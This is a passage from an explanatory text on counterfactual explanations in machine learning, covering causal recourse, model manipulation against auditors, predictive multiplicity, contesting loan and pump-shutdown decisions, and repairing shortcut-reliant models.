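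Barocas and colleagues identify other assumptions that are easy to overlook. One is that moving further in the recommended direction always helps. A credit model might favour people who have spent two to four years in their job but not those who have spent five or more. A pump model might advise a shutdown when vibration is high, but also when it is very low, which can mean that the pump has lost its load.

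Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, show how large the error from ignoring such links can be. In their example, a lender requires income to exceed spending by 1 unit, and an applicant has an income of 1 and spending of 0.5. If spending stays the same, the applicant needs 0.5 more income. But if people spend a fraction α of every extra unit they earn, then:

required increase = 0.5 / (1 − α)

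At α = 0.5, the applicant needs a raise of one unit, twice the amount in the counterfactual. If α is 1 or more, no raise is enough.

Links between inputs can also make the task easier. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank. The model grants a loan when salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000. A counterfactual that changes only the salary asks for $100,000. But suppose people save 30% of their salary. A causal model can then work out the effect of a raise in three steps:

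1. Find the part of the balance that salary does not explain: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = $2,500.
2. Set the salary to a new value, such as $85,000.
3. Recompute the balance: 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000.

The total is now 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000, so a $10,000 raise is enough, not $25,000. Karimi and colleagues propose searching in this way for the action that takes the least effort, instead of for the closest input. They prove that making only the changes listed in a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to work only if those changes don't affect any other inputs.

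### What the causal repair demands

The three steps need a causal graph, which shows the variables that affect each other, and structural equations, which give the size of each effect. In the example, the 30% was given, but in practice people have to estimate such figures. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that no amount of data can make the result certain. Two sets of equations can give the same predictions for everything anyone could observe, even in a randomised experiment, but different answers about what would have happened to a particular person.

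One study compared several ways of estimating the causal equations in a simulated loan task with seven variables. When the lender's model was linear, advice based on linear equations worked for only 19% of applicants. With two other types of lender's model, it worked for 80% and 94%. A method that averaged over many possible equations and left a safety margin worked for 100% with all three models, although applicants had to make slightly larger changes. This method still depended on a correct causal graph.

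Data often cannot settle the graph either. In the pump's records, for instance, the two readings fall together, by 2.5 °C for every 1 mm/s. Vibration may be heating the bearing through friction, or heat may be distorting the bearing and making it vibrate. Both stories fit the records, but they disagree about which action would change the advice:

| Action | If vibration causes the heat | If heat causes the vibration |
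|---|---|---|
| Reduce vibration to 5.8 mm/s | Bearing cools to 81 °C; pump may run | Bearing stays at 84 °C; shutdown |
| Cool the bearing to 81 °C | Vibration stays at 7 mm/s; shutdown | Vibration falls to 5.8 mm/s; pump may run |
| Do both | Pump may run | Pump may run |

Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, use a mortgage example with the same structure, in which savings might reduce debt or debt might prevent saving. Their method looks for the least demanding action that works under every causal graph compatible with the data. Such an action may not exist, so they also tried requiring an action to work under only some of the graphs.

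In a simulation with 20 variables, the strict version offered advice to 341 of 1,000 people, and that advice worked for 251 of them (74%). The relaxed version offered advice to 436 people, but that advice worked for only 184 (42%). Even the strict version's advice failed about a quarter of the time, because the method still had to estimate the equations for each graph.

Plečko and colleagues think a full causal model is too much to ask for in most practical applications. They also point out that circumstances change between attempts. A student who fails an exam and retakes it after going to office hours may also have slept better or worse the second time.

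This problem is often easier for operators than for lenders. Operators can check for a sensor fault without a causal model, because a fault can change one reading alone. If they want to change how the pump runs, they may be able to throttle the flow slightly and watch both readings. The model then assesses the actual new state, so nobody has to predict it. As with the fan, this shows only whether the advice has changed, not whether the pump is safer.

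### Noise and retraining

Chukwu and colleagues found that noise affected counterfactuals, which tend to lie close to the decision boundary, much more than it affected the model's original classifications. When they added random noise with 0.4 times the signal's spread to one set of heart signals, fewer than 40% of the counterfactuals from two of the four methods still produced the foil. When the noise was three times as strong, the model still classified more than 65% of the original signals correctly.

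A third method, CoMTE, held up better because it replaces the signal with a real recording from another class. These recordings lie further from the boundary, but they differ from the original at many points, so they explain less. Chukwu and colleagues warn that a counterfactual can score well on robustness and still be of little use. Maragno and colleagues' boxes offer a firmer guarantee against noise, but only for the model used to compute them.

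Retraining a model can make a saved counterfactual false. Suppose the plant retrains the pump model on new records, and the 6 in its formula becomes 5.8. At 5.2 mm/s and 84 °C, the score is now 0.5 × (5.2 − 5.8) + 0.1 × (84 − 80) = 0.1, so the model advises a shutdown. An operator who wrote "OK below 5.2" on a card beside the screen now has a false rule. Checking the rule takes a single run of the updated model, but someone has to remember to do it.

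Barocas and colleagues report a proposal by Wachter and colleagues that the law treat a counterfactual given to a loan applicant as a promise, which the lender would have to honour even if the model had since changed. A plant can't sensibly do the same, since it may have updated the model because the old threshold was unsafe.

Explanations can also become invalid because people follow them. According to *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025), this may happen when the advice relies on effects of the outcome rather than its causes. If many operators cool worn bearings with fans, the records will include many pumps that failed despite having cool bearings. A model retrained on those records would no longer treat a low temperature as a sign that a pump is sound.

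### Models built to look harmless

A dishonest supplier can go further and shape the model so that a properly conducted search gives a misleading answer. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with search methods that start at the actual input and can get stuck in a local minimum. The researchers trained neural networks so that the search got stuck for ordinary inputs but found a much closer counterfactual when the input was given a small, secret change.

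One of their models predicted violent crime in US communities. An auditor who used the method of Wachter and colleagues would have found that the average distance to a low-risk prediction was nearly equal for mostly Black communities (35.7) and the others (35.3). After the secret change, the average for the other communities fell to 1.8, about a twentieth as far. The model's accuracy was 80.9%, too close to an ordinary model's 81.2% to alert the auditor. With three other search methods, including DiCE, the change reduced the distance by a factor of 2.3 to 4.5.

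The auditor's mistake would have been to treat the distances as the smallest possible. Slack and colleagues tried three defences:

- Adding random noise to the input before the search cut the advantage from about 20-fold to 1.2-fold, but the accuracy of the model trained against this defence was only 75.3%.
- Using a smaller model also weakened the attack, though accuracy fell from about 80% to 72%.
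- Letting the search change fewer features made the attack less effective with little loss of accuracy, but an auditor who leaves features out may miss the one that matters.

The attack worked only if the supplier knew which search method the auditor would use, and the researchers tested it only on neural networks. A method guaranteed to find the closest counterfactual would not get stuck in this way, but it may take too long to run on large models. The more recent results of Hinns and colleagues are more worrying in one respect, because the provider in their study hid the role of sensitive features without tampering with the model.

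An operator is more likely to encounter the same instability by accident. If the vibration reading moves from 7.0 to 7.1 mm/s and the explanation switches from vibration to temperature, the two counterfactuals may be almost equally close, or the search may have failed to find the closest one. The software could repeat the search with several readings within the sensors' normal error. If the explanations differ, it should show all of them so that the operator doesn't use the limited time to investigate only the one that happened to come up.

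## Whether a counterfactual can show that a decision is wrong

Suppose the software at the pump accurately shows every close counterfactual it can find. The operator then knows where the advice would change, but still has to judge whether the advice is wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* that counterfactuals are weak evidence on that question. They write mainly about decision subjects who want a decision reversed, such as people refused a bank loan.

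### Four things an applicant might prove

A bank wants to lend to people who will repay. It cannot observe this in advance, so it estimates the chance of repayment from recorded facts and lends when the estimate is above a cut-off. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four claims that a refused applicant might try to establish, from strongest to weakest:

- The applicant would in fact have repaid.
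- Given the applicant's true details, the real chance of repayment was above the cut-off.
- The model makes a mistake of that second kind about somebody similar.
- The model's estimate is inaccurate for somebody similar, whether or not this changes a decision.

They call a decision "normatively contestable" if the first claim is true, "epistemically contestable" if the second is true, and "somewhere contestable" if the third is true. They call the fourth claim "somewhere inaccuracy".

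The first two claims concern this applicant, and a bank that follows its own principles should reverse the refusal if the applicant can prove either. One can be true without the other, because someone with poor prospects may win the lottery and repay. The last two claims are only that the model has a fault in cases similar to the applicant's, and most models have faults somewhere.

### An error nearby

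A counterfactual seems to reveal a mistake when it conflicts with the intuition that very similar people should get the same decision. According to the paper's first theorem, if two similar cases ought to get the same decision and the model treats them differently, the model must be wrong about one of them, but the proof does not show which one.

The paper's counterexample uses a single input x between 0 and 1. The true chance of repayment equals x, and the bank should lend when x is at least 0.5. The model's estimate is 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise, and the model lends when the estimate is above 0.5. Two cases count as similar if their x values differ by less than 0.1.

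| x | True chance of repayment | Model's estimate | Right decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | refuse | refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | refuse | lend |
| 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.48 | lend | refuse |
| 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.52 | lend | lend |

The first two rows are the counterexample. The model rightly refuses the applicant at 0.20, but it would wrongly lend at 0.26. (The paper puts the mistake at 0.25, but the estimate there is exactly 0.5, so under the paper's formula the model would still refuse.) The last two rows show the opposite mistake. The applicant at 0.76 also has a close counterfactual, at 0.74, but the model is wrong to refuse this applicant. Both applicants can point to a similar case that the model would accept, so someone would have to know the true chances to tell which of them has a good complaint.

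The intuition about similar cases can also fail. Even a perfect model with a cut-off of 0.5 would refuse a loan at 0.49 and grant one at 0.51, because any cut-off separates some similar cases. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of two nearly identical applicants, aged 17 and 18, of whom only the older can legally take out a loan. A close counterfactual is therefore suspicious only if there is reason to think the right cut-off does not lie between the two cases.

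They also found a conflict in real German credit data. A model refused someone a loan of 1,344 but would have approved one of 1,382. Asking for more money should not improve an applicant's chances, so at least one of these decisions is hard to defend, but it could be the approval. This was the closest counterfactual for any rejected applicant, and the model was poor. It was right in 68% of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in about 70%.

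Feature importance proves even less. Suppose LIME, a common feature-importance method, shows that asking for a larger loan raises the estimated chance of repayment. If LIME describes the model accurately enough, this establishes only the fourth claim, that the estimates are wrong somewhere nearby, and every decision there may still be right.

### When equally good models disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues then look for evidence about the case itself. One kind is predictive multiplicity, where models that are equally accurate overall disagree about a case. This can happen because training involves choices with no single right answer, such as the random seed, and different choices can produce models that make their mistakes about different people.

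In an invented example, a bank trains 20 equally good models that differ only in such choices. For one applicant, 7 accept and 13 reject. If accepting is right, 13 models are wrong, and if rejecting is right, 7 are wrong. At least 7 of the 20 are therefore wrong whatever the truth is:

estimated lower bound on the chance of error = min(7/20, 13/20) = 0.35

Nobody needs to know the right decision to calculate this. But the argument assumes that the applicant's recorded details are correct, that the model in use is a random draw from the same process as the other models, and that the bank has no good reason to think it is better than the others. The bank must also choose the 20 models without regard to this applicant.

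The chance of error here is over the random choices made in training. If the bank repeated its whole procedure many times, at least about 35% of the resulting models would get this applicant wrong. The theorem does not give the chance that this particular refusal is wrong. If refusing is right, the model in use made the right decision, even though 7 of the 20 models did not. The bound also cannot exceed 0.5, so it cannot show on its own that a decision is more likely wrong than right.

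A counterfactual can show that a decision depended on an accident of training. Freiesleben and colleagues consider such a decision hard to defend. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a paper about medicine, reports Creel and Hellman's view that an isolated arbitrary decision is not wrong in itself, unless the person has some other right that makes arbitrariness matter. The paper still proposes requiring all the equally valid models to agree.

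Twenty models give only a rough estimate. With 7 acceptances out of 20, the true share of models that would accept could be from about 18% to 57%. The estimated bound also tends to be too low, because the formula always takes the smaller group. If the true split were even, the true bound would be 0.5, but estimates from samples of 20 would average about 0.41. Even when the bound is zero, the decision could still be wrong, since all 20 models may have learned the same mistake from the same flawed records.

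Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, call the same measure the "conflict ratio" and show that it depends on how the models are made. In one simulation, half of the cases were impossible to predict, so the models should have split evenly on them. The measure greatly underestimated this disagreement when it was calculated from 10,000 models trained on identical data, but came close to the right answer with 200 models that were each trained on a different random resample of the data. They counted any model within 10 percentage points of the best one's 78% accuracy as comparable, which is a generous threshold, so some of the disagreement could come from models that nobody would choose to use.

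Models that are equally accurate may also agree on most people. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess inmates' risk of reoffending. Using records of about 17,500 releases, they trained many similarly accurate models and found that these agreed far more often than in the theoretical worst case. Where the models disagree, Singh and Castillo propose giving the inmate the lowest risk that any model assigns, which settles doubt in the inmate's favour. The equivalent for a pump might be to shut it down if any model advises it, since the worse mistake there is to keep a failing pump running.

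### Wrong values and missing facts

The second kind of evidence is a wrong input value. If the applicant can prove that a recorded value is false, and the model would lend on the true value, then the refusal was wrong, assuming that the model itself is right. Freiesleben and colleagues think that a bank can hardly reject this assumption, because it would be questioning the model it relies on. But an applicant cannot rely fully on both this argument and predictive multiplicity, because an applicant who appeals to predictive multiplicity accepts the recorded data and disputes the model.

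The third kind is a relevant fact that the model never received. For example, a student whom software has flagged for cheating can produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that using extra facts never leads to more wrong decisions on average, provided the estimates make the best possible use of the information.

Suppose 100 pumps have the same readings, and 70 of them would fail before the end of the shift. Shutting down all 100 leads to 30 needless shutdowns. But a fitter has just greased the bearings on 20 of the pumps, and the model has no record of this. Greasing can warm a sound bearing for a while. Only 4 of these 20 pumps would fail, compared with 66 of the other 80. An operator who keeps the 20 running and shuts down the 80 makes 18 mistakes (4 failures and 14 needless shutdowns) instead of 30.

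Four of these 18 mistakes are pumps that fail while running, which is much worse than a needless shutdown. The proof counts both kinds of mistake equally, which makes sense only if the cut-off is 50%. If the plant shuts down any pump with more than a 10% chance of failure, the greased pumps' 20% chance is still too high, so the extra fact is no reason to overrule the model.

### Which faults a counterfactual exposes

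Huang and Grote start from the ways a decision can go wrong and ask whether a counterfactual would help the decision subject notice each one.

Counterfactuals are most useful when the model relies on a forbidden attribute. If the attribute is race, the counterfactual alone may be enough for a complaint. In other cases it is only part of the evidence. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder and whose applications for low-skilled service jobs failed after he took personality tests. His complaint depends on the counterfactual that a better test result would have got him an interview. He also has to show that his illness lowered his score but does not affect how well he does the job. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support this, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might have no such reports.

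This does not contradict Freiesleben and colleagues, who deliberately leave out ethical objections. A counterfactual about race shows that the decision depended on something the employer should have ignored, so the decision is improper even if the applicant would have been bad at the job.

The applicant also has to receive the right counterfactual. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and might still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. Checking every combination of changes takes 3 model runs for two attributes with two values each, 7 for three attributes and 1,023 for ten. Huang and Grote argue that a complaint may rest on any counterfactual that would have changed the decision, even if it is not the minimal one, because the choice of distance measure is open to dispute.

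A second fault is that a generally accurate model fails to generalise to one person. In their example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that it would have predicted a lower risk if he ate meat. The pattern is reasonable, since vegan diets often contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. The counterfactual helps by showing which pattern the model used, but a reviewer needs medical knowledge to see that the pattern does not apply to him. Yaojun might also have received a counterfactual about his sleep instead, which would not have shown that the model relied on his diet.

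The third group of faults is errors in data or computation, such as a clerical slip, an outdated record or a wrong formula. As with Aisha's mortgage, a counterfactual reveals these only by luck, and checking the record works better. But even checking the record may not reveal a wrong formula. If the bank has the right income and debts but divides them incorrectly, someone has to recalculate the ratio by hand to find the error.

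### Enough for a review

How strong the evidence from a counterfactual must be depends on whether the applicant wants the decision overturned or reviewed. Huang and Grote distinguish these two standards and adopt the lower one, for review, which requires only a serious possibility of error.

This removes much of the apparent disagreement between the two papers. The person who was refused a loan of 1,344 but would have been lent 1,382 cannot prove that the refusal was wrong, but does have good reason to ask someone to review it. The standard still has to exclude some complaints. If a nearby error were always enough, almost every decision would qualify, because almost every model makes some errors. The counterfactual should conflict with something people have good reason to believe, such as that asking for more money does not make repayment more likely.

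Decision subjects could look for such evidence with the limited number of queries that Huang and Grote propose. The institution could then not choose only harmless explanations, and they could use what they know about their own lives. Behm, for example, could test the personality score directly instead of learning that a doctorate would have got him the job.

Because the number of queries is limited, the subject has to choose which queries to make. One approach is to test the most plausible suspicion first, and another is to spread the queries across different kinds of information, such as demographic and financial details. Huang and Grote suggest that institutions could help by publishing which features matter most on average, in addition to providing a case worker. They acknowledge drawbacks besides the case worker's time. People who learn how a model decides can adapt their applications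 to it, and those who are already privileged are often best placed to do so. Companies may also object to revealing business secrets.

Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to query the model a limited number of times. They want institutions to report how much equally good models disagree about a person, show people the data held about them, and accept further evidence. They say the EU's General Data Protection Regulation arguably already gives people these rights.

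### What changes for an operator

An operator who can open the record and freely query the model avoids many of these obstacles. If the model has only a few inputs, they can test every combination that worries them.

Many queries together can reveal a pattern that a single counterfactual does not reveal. In the example with one input, an operator could map the whole range and find that the model lends only when x is between about 0.25 and 0.75. If a higher x never makes repayment less likely, it cannot be right to lend at 0.7 and refuse at 0.9, so the operator has strong evidence against the model as a whole. But the limit set by the first theorem remains, because each query shows only what the model would do. To tell whether the model is wrong at 0.2, the operator still needs outside knowledge, such as how often earlier borrowers with a similar x repaid.

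Some outside knowledge, such as a split among 20 models or a sensor's history of drift, is a reason not to rely on the advice but is not evidence that the pump is safe. A reading of 4.8 mm/s on a handheld meter and a bearing that looks sound on inspection are evidence of its safety. An operator who has only reasons to doubt the advice should look for more information or take the safer action. Frohnapfel and colleagues similarly recommend that organisations involve a human when models disagree strongly, rather than rely on the automated decision alone. This helps only if the human can get information that the models lack.

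*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on whether the arbitrary choice of model affects experts' decisions. The researchers worked with a selective US university that received 19,545 applications. They trained two similarly accurate models to predict admission and, for each applicant, randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. The scores ran from 1 to 10, and the two models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. Among these applicants, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points (p = 0.21).

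That is encouraging, but the experiment does not rule out an effect large enough to matter to applicants. The 95% interval is about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, and only about 4% of these applicants got in, so the upper end would be a relative increase of about a quarter. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and used the score mainly to decide which applications needed attention. An operator who sees little besides the score has less information to check it against.

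Experts' own judgement sometimes corrects the model, but not always. Lee and colleagues cite a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which staff screening calls to a child welfare hotline were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Albright, however, found that after a bail reform in Kentucky, judges overrode the recommended default in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. An organisation could guard against such disparities by requiring anyone who overrules the system to record which fact the system missed or got wrong.

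Operators may also need to dispute the rule behind a decision. In *Arguing with AI*, Diakopoulos (2026) distinguishes an explanation of how a system reached its output from a justification, which gives reasons why the output is acceptable. He reports Veluwenkamp and Buijsman's view that operators who contest a decision need access to those reasons and the authority to act on them. The counterfactual at 5.2 mm/s is only an explanation. A justification might be that bearings vibrating above that level have often failed within hours. The operator could then show that the reading of 7 mm/s is false, or argue that the plant is being too cautious with a pump that has a standby ready to take over.

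## Correcting the decision, the record or the model

An operator who has good reason to doubt the shutdown advice can overrule it, correct a false reading and run the model again, or ask an engineer to change the model. Overruling the advice changes only that decision. Fixing a faulty sensor also affects later decisions about the same pump, and changing the model affects every pump it monitors. A correction that affects more decisions has to be checked on more cases before anyone relies on it.

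### Overriding one decision

An override makes sense when the operator knows something that the model has no input for, for example that a fitter has just greased the bearing. The readings are correct, so the record needs no correction, and one greased bearing does not justify retraining the model. The operator confirms the fact, decides what to do, writes down the advice and the reason for rejecting it, and sets a time to check again. The reason may stop applying by then, since fresh grease does not explain a bearing that is still at 84 °C hours later.

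It is hard to check afterwards whether an override was right. Suppose an operator keeps a pump running when the model would have stopped it. A pump with a 20% risk of failure survives the shift four times out of five, so one shift without a failure proves little. Even after ten such overrides without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The plant would need 29 in a row to rule out a rate above 10%. If the operator instead stops a pump that the model would have kept running, nobody sees whether it would have failed, and the plant learns something only if a fitter opens and inspects the bearing.

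Overrides typically fail by leaving the cause of the error in place. If a sensor reads too high, the next shift gets the same bad advice. Some operators will follow it, and others will get used to ignoring the advice, even when it is right. Logging the reason for each override helps, because someone can notice that the same sensor is behind six of them.

### Correcting a reading and running the model again

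In the pump's counterfactual, the model would not have advised a shutdown if vibration had been 5.2 mm/s. The operator therefore measures the vibration at the bearing with a handheld meter. The meter shows 5.0 mm/s while the screen shows 7.0, so the sensor reads 2 mm/s too high. The earlier what-if query also used 5.0 mm/s, so with the corrected reading the score is again −0.1 and the model no longer advises a shutdown.

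The counterfactual told the operator where to look, and that only an error of at least 1.8 mm/s would matter. It was not evidence of an error, since it would have been equally true with a perfect sensor. The evidence came from the meter. (Editing one step of a language-model agent's record and rerunning from there is a similar correction, with randomness as an added problem.)

A score of −0.1 is close to the boundary, so the operator should also try values around the corrected one. If the meter is accurate to within 0.3 mm/s, the true vibration could be 5.3 mm/s, which would raise the score to 0.05, and the model would advise a shutdown. Even if the vibration is exactly 5.0 mm/s, the model advises a shutdown once the bearing passes 85 °C, one degree above the present reading. The operator can reasonably let the pump run, but should measure the vibration again and watch the temperature.

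A technician should compare the two instruments at another pump speed before anyone applies the same correction to later readings. A single comparison fits both a sensor that always reads 2 mm/s too high and one that always reads 40% too high. When the screen shows 10.5 mm/s, the true value would be 8.5 in the first case and 7.5 in the second.

It also matters when the fault began. Suppose the sensor was already reading 2 mm/s too high when it produced the records used to train the model. The model then learned what tends to happen to pumps recorded at 7 mm/s when they were really vibrating at 5. Entering the true value would make the pump look safer than the records justify. The plant would have to correct the old records and retrain the model before it could use the corrected reading.

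The most likely mistake is to stop checking as soon as the model gives the answer the operator wanted. Suppose the temperature sensor also reads 2 °C too low. With both readings corrected, the score is 0.5(5.0 − 6) + 0.1(86 − 80) = 0.1, and the model advises a shutdown after all. A search for counterfactuals encourages this mistake because it returns only changes that would produce the foil. An operator who wants the pump to run gets no prompt to look for errors in the other direction. One remedy is to ask for a second counterfactual after the correction, with a shutdown as the foil. The result would be a bearing temperature just above 85 °C, which would give the operator a reason to check that sensor too.

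### A repair that only moves the mistake

Suppose nobody had found the sensor fault. The pump ran on without trouble, and the plant concluded that the model was too cautious. An engineer changes the 6 in the formula to 8, so that the model would let a pump run at 7 mm/s and 84 °C, and then tries both versions on four cases from the archive:

| Recorded readings | What happened | Old formula | New formula |
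|---|---|---|---|
| 7 mm/s, 84 °C | pump was sound | shutdown (0.9) | run (−0.1) |
| 8 mm/s, 78 °C | pump failed | shutdown (0.8) | run (−0.2) |
| 9 mm/s, 82 °C | pump failed | shutdown (1.7) | shutdown (0.7) |
| 5 mm/s, 80 °C | pump was sound | run (−0.5) | run (−1.5) |

The new formula gets the case that prompted the repair right, and both formulas are right in three cases out of four. But the old formula's mistake was a needless shutdown, while the new one would have kept a failing pump running. This problem gets worse when someone replaces the sensor, because the model will then keep pumps running that actually vibrate at 7 mm/s.

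A repair therefore has to be tested on cases it was not designed for, with each kind of mistake counted separately. Overall accuracy would have shown no change here.

### Finding what the model relies on

Most models have no single number to adjust, so engineers first need to find out what the model wrongly relies on. Often it is a shortcut, a feature that accompanied the right answer in the training data without being a reason for it. Researchers call such models Clever Hans predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.

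With two readings, an ordinary counterfactual can reveal a shortcut. With an image it may change thousands of pixels, and people may not see what the changes have in common. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, search among concepts that people can name instead:

1. Collect a library of concepts, such as stripes, snow or blur, usually with 100 images that show each concept and 100 that do not.
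2. For each concept, find the direction in the model's internal representation that separates the two sets of images.
3. Take an image that the model got wrong, and find a small combination of concepts to add or remove that would make the model give the right answer. The search may not add a concept that is already in the image or remove one that is absent.
4. Rank the concepts by how much of each the correction needed.

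To test this, they trained 20 models with a planted shortcut. For example, one model's training images showed dogs only in snow, and the model then failed to recognise dogs elsewhere. The method ranked the planted concept among the top three for 95% of the mistakes on average, compared with 4% for models without the shortcut.

They also tried it on medical images. A model trained on frontal chest X-rays made mistakes on X-rays taken from the side, and in all 150 mistakes examined, the side view was the concept whose removal would have helped most. A model for skin conditions was trained on 259 images of allergic contact dermatitis on the lightest skin but only 24 on dark skin. In 23 of 24 misdiagnoses of dark-skinned patients with this condition, dark skin was among the three concepts whose removal would have helped most.

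Nobody can change the patient to act on that last counterfactual, but it clearly points to the missing training images. Other model errors can be corrected without retraining. Abid and colleagues describe a pathologist who finds that the colours in his slides differ from those in the training data, and who can adjust his images before running the model.

The method can identify only concepts that someone has put in the library. When the planted concept was missing, the method returned related ones, which may or may not be enough of a hint. It also diagnoses faults without repairing them, and Abid and colleagues left for later work the question of whether it helps people repair models better.

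### Training on edited examples

One way to remove a shortcut is to add training examples in which it no longer predicts the answer. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to create such examples by editing film reviews. The editors had to reverse the opinion in each review, keep the text coherent and change nothing unnecessary. "One of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie", with 3 stars out of 10, became "one of the wildest", with 8 stars. Editing a review took about five minutes.

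These are counterfactuals in a different sense from the pump's, which changes what the model advises. Editing a review changes the correct answer, regardless of any model's output, so a model can learn something new from the edited version.

Models trained on ordinary reviews had learned, for instance, that "horror" suggests a bad review and "romantic" a good one. The editors left such words alone because they do not express an opinion. Each word therefore appeared in both versions of a review, once with each label, and stopped being useful as a clue. The effect on a simple linear classifier was large:

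| Reviews used for training | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% |
| 3,400, half of them edited | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% |
| 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% |

Replacing half of the 3,400 original reviews with edited ones lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews by 1.4 percentage points and raised it on edited ones by 33. Collecting more than five times as many ordinary reviews helped far less. BERT, a larger language model, had less room to improve. Its accuracy rose from 86.1% to 95.1% on edited reviews and fell by 1.7 points on the originals.

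Edited test reviews favour a model trained on edited reviews, since the same group of people wrote both, and BERT could distinguish edited reviews from originals 77% of the time. Text from other sources is a fairer test. Kaushik and colleagues tested five types of model on Amazon product reviews, Twitter posts and Yelp business reviews. Training with edited reviews improved results in 14 of the 15 comparisons, by 0.5 to 17 points.

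According to *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021), the editors can also introduce a new fault when they change only a few of the relevant features, which is likely if they fall into simple habits. Suppose that for each record of a failed pump, an engineer writes a matching record of a sound one by lowering the vibration and leaving the temperature as it was. Every temperature then appears once with "failed" and once with "sound", so the model learns that temperature is irrelevant.

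Software can now write the edits, but training on poor ones can make a model less accurate. *Macro* (2026) compared three sources of generated counterfactuals on two text-classification data sets. Only the paper's own method improved accuracy on both, and one of the others lowered it on both, by 0.8% and 2.2%. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) found that augmentation generally made models more robust on one data set, but cross-lingual augmentation generally made them less robust. *COFFEQA* (2026) notes that few researchers have used the approach to fine-tune large language models, so it is unclear how well these results apply to the systems many operators now use.

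### Letting an expert judge the model's counterfactuals

Editing thousands of cases by hand is slow, and the editors may never change the feature that misleads the model. Counterfactual knowledge distillation finds the model's weaknesses using the model's own counterfactuals, which a person only has to judge. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced the method. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) extended and tested it in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*.

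One of their data sets comes from tests of whether chemicals harm the ovaries of rats. The model has to tell young follicles, the structures that hold egg cells, from growing ones. The correct criterion is the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles also tend to be larger, and the model had learned to go by size. The method works as follows:

1. For each image, software generates a counterfactual that changes the model's answer. Here it might enlarge a young follicle until the model calls it growing.
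2. A teacher, ideally an expert in the subject, compares the two images and judges whether the correct answer has changed too. An enlarged young follicle is still young.
3. If the correct answer has not changed, the new image joins the training data with its original label.
4. The model trains again on the larger data set.
5. The software repeats the process and keeps the version with the highest feedback accuracy, which is the share of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts as real changes of class.

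*Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) calls a counterfactual true if it changes a feature that really determines the class, and false if it changes a misleading one. Both kinds are valid counterfactuals, and the false ones help repair the model because they supply examples the training data lacked, such as large young follicles.

Bender and colleagues measured success by average group accuracy. They divided the images into four groups, by correct class and by whether the misleading feature was present, and averaged the accuracy of the four groups, so that rare combinations counted as much as common ones. The last column gives the best result of the five other methods they tried:

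| Task | Misleading feature | Before | After | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | background | 51.1% | 94.5% | 78.6% |
| Smiling or not | copyright tag | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% |
| Blond or not | sex | 72.7% | 79.1% | 77.5% |
| Cancer in tissue | hospital's staining | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| Stage of follicle | size | 65.9% | 83.9% | 79.8% |

Several of the other methods required information about which images contained the misleading feature, and here that information was perfect. Counterfactual knowledge distillation doesn't need it, which is an advantage because engineers often don't know what the misleading feature is.

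The gains depend on the teacher. In most of the experiments, the teacher was another model trained on data without the shortcut, which a plant would not normally have. Human judgements also improved the model, but Bender and colleagues tested them only on the simple squares. When the teacher accepted or rejected images at random, the model did no better than guessing. In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025) gave every counterfactual the incorrect label that the original classifier had assigned to it, and still obtained accurate models that relied less on shortcuts. The models may have been able to learn from these labels because they were consistently wrong.

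The software that generates the counterfactuals matters as much. With three older generators, the cancer model either did not improve or got worse, falling from 55.3% to as low as 48.4%.

Judging counterfactuals also takes the expert's time. In a later comparison, four counterfactuals were generated for each of 1,000 images. At five seconds per judgement, an expert would need more than five and a half hours for one round.

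### Why the repaired model needs new test cases

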